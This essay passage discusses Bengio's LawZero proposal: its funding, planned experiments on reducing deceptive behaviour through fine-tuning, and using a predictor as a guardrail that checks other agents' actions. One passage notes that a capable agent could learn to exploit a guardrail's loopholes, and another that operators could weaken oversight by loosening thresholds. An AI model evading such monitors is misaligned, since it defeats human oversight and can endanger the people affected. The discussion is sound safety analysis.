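There is also some evidence that training a model to act can harm its predictions. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Margaret Li and others found that tuning language models to act as assistants made them worse at predicting text. Those models are now old, and a model that gets worse at predicting text may not get worse at forecasting what an action will do. The finding supports keeping a separate model for prediction, but gives little indication of whether that model could match a trained agent at completing tasks.

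A direct comparison would test both systems on the same long tasks with the same amount of computing, including the computing used to make forecasts. LawZero would need a trained predictor first.

### What LawZero can afford

In the April 2026 interview, Bengio said that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with several governments. He was fairly confident it would soon reach hundreds of millions. In November, Be Giant reported that the organisation had launched in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic backing. The report did not specify the currency or mention government money.

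Bengio thinks hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. Even at two billion dollars, LawZero's US$35 million would cover less than 2%. LawZero therefore aims to produce evidence that persuades companies, governments or donors to pay for the rest.

It describes two kinds of planned experiment. In the first, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, using the new objective and contextualized data. They would compare each model's honesty and ability with those of an ordinary open model of the same size, trained on the same underlying data. Matching size and data would make the comparison fair, though the models would be too small to compete commercially.

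The second kind involves fine-tuning a larger existing model, preferably one that has had no reinforcement learning. This is much cheaper than training from scratch and would produce a more useful system, but it gives up the mathematical guarantee. The researchers hope deceptive behaviour will decline as fine-tuning continues, without a loss of ability.

Measuring that loss has already proved difficult. Bengio said that most of the open models LawZero examined did worse on benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A fall in scores might therefore not be caused by the new objective. The researchers could check by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on ordinary text for the same length of time and comparing the scores.

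In the short term, LawZero plans to release the software that contextualizes data and to build a small guardrail, possibly by fine-tuning an open model. Bengio expects the agentic version to take "more years than months", and the companies he hopes to persuade will keep improving their own agents in the meantime.

### A guardrail for other companies' agents

An intermediate option is to leave existing agents as they are and use the predictor only to check their actions. The predictor then doesn't have to find good plans, which is the hardest part of competing with trained agents. Companies could also add the predictor to their existing monitors without changing how they train their models. Bengio presents this option as a way to reduce some of the risk and gain time for the more ambitious version.

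In a 2021 discussion with Ngo about what a safer AI could be used for, Yudkowsky questioned whether that kind of restricted ability would be enough. He accepted that an AI doing science only on observations it had not influenced might be less dangerous than one running its own experiments, but he knew of no use for it that would be decisive in preventing a catastrophe. A guardrail might be valuable without being decisive, particularly if it caught dangerous behaviour in agents helping to design their successors, which Bengio regards as the most dangerous use of untrusted AI.

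The cost of a guardrail depends on how capable it has to be. Wiblin estimated that training a predictor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing bill, and Bengio agreed. Bengio also said in the interview that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. A small guardrail might therefore work well against ordinary mistakes, but a highly capable agent that had learned to exploit the guardrail's loopholes would probably require a much larger one.

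### Would operators loosen it?

Even a good guardrail slows an agent down and sometimes blocks harmless actions. The operator can reduce both problems by raising the threshold, which takes one edit to a configuration file.

Suppose that raising it lets the website system repair five more faults in every 100, but increases the chance of losing all customer data from one in 10,000 repairs to one in 1,000. After 100 repairs, the company will see about five extra successes. The chance that it has seen no data loss is still

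0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

In nine cases out of ten, the company's own experience would suggest that the old threshold was too strict. If a competitor had already loosened its guardrail, the company would also be losing customers.

Gwern expected this sort of pressure to weaken human oversight, and gave American military drones as an example. The air force had trouble finding enough pilots to supervise them, and he saw signs that the remaining supervisors were becoming rubber stamps. Bengio says similar pressure leads AI companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid, since a company that held back alone would fall behind.

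The competitive pressure is weaker where failures are expensive and easy to trace. Bengio expects early demand for the Scientist AI in fields that need high reliability, and Wiblin suggested banking and the military. A bank that pays for every mistaken transfer has more reason to keep its guardrail strict than an operator whose agent harms people outside the company, unless the law makes the operator pay for that harm.

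Karnofsky considered the possibility that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals. He argued that anyone in such a hurry would ignore safety theory too, so security measures would be needed to stop them from launching unsafe agents. Bengio likewise wants governments to require evidence of safety, and to make treaties so that no country has to choose between caution and falling behind. He thinks both would be easier once a safe and competitive system exists, since governments now fear that strict rules would hold back their own companies.

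He also thinks society should decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator that set the threshold would also have to control the harm event and the safe default. Otherwise, an operator forbidden to raise the threshold could get much the same result by defining harm more narrowly, or by choosing a riskier default that made every other action look safe.
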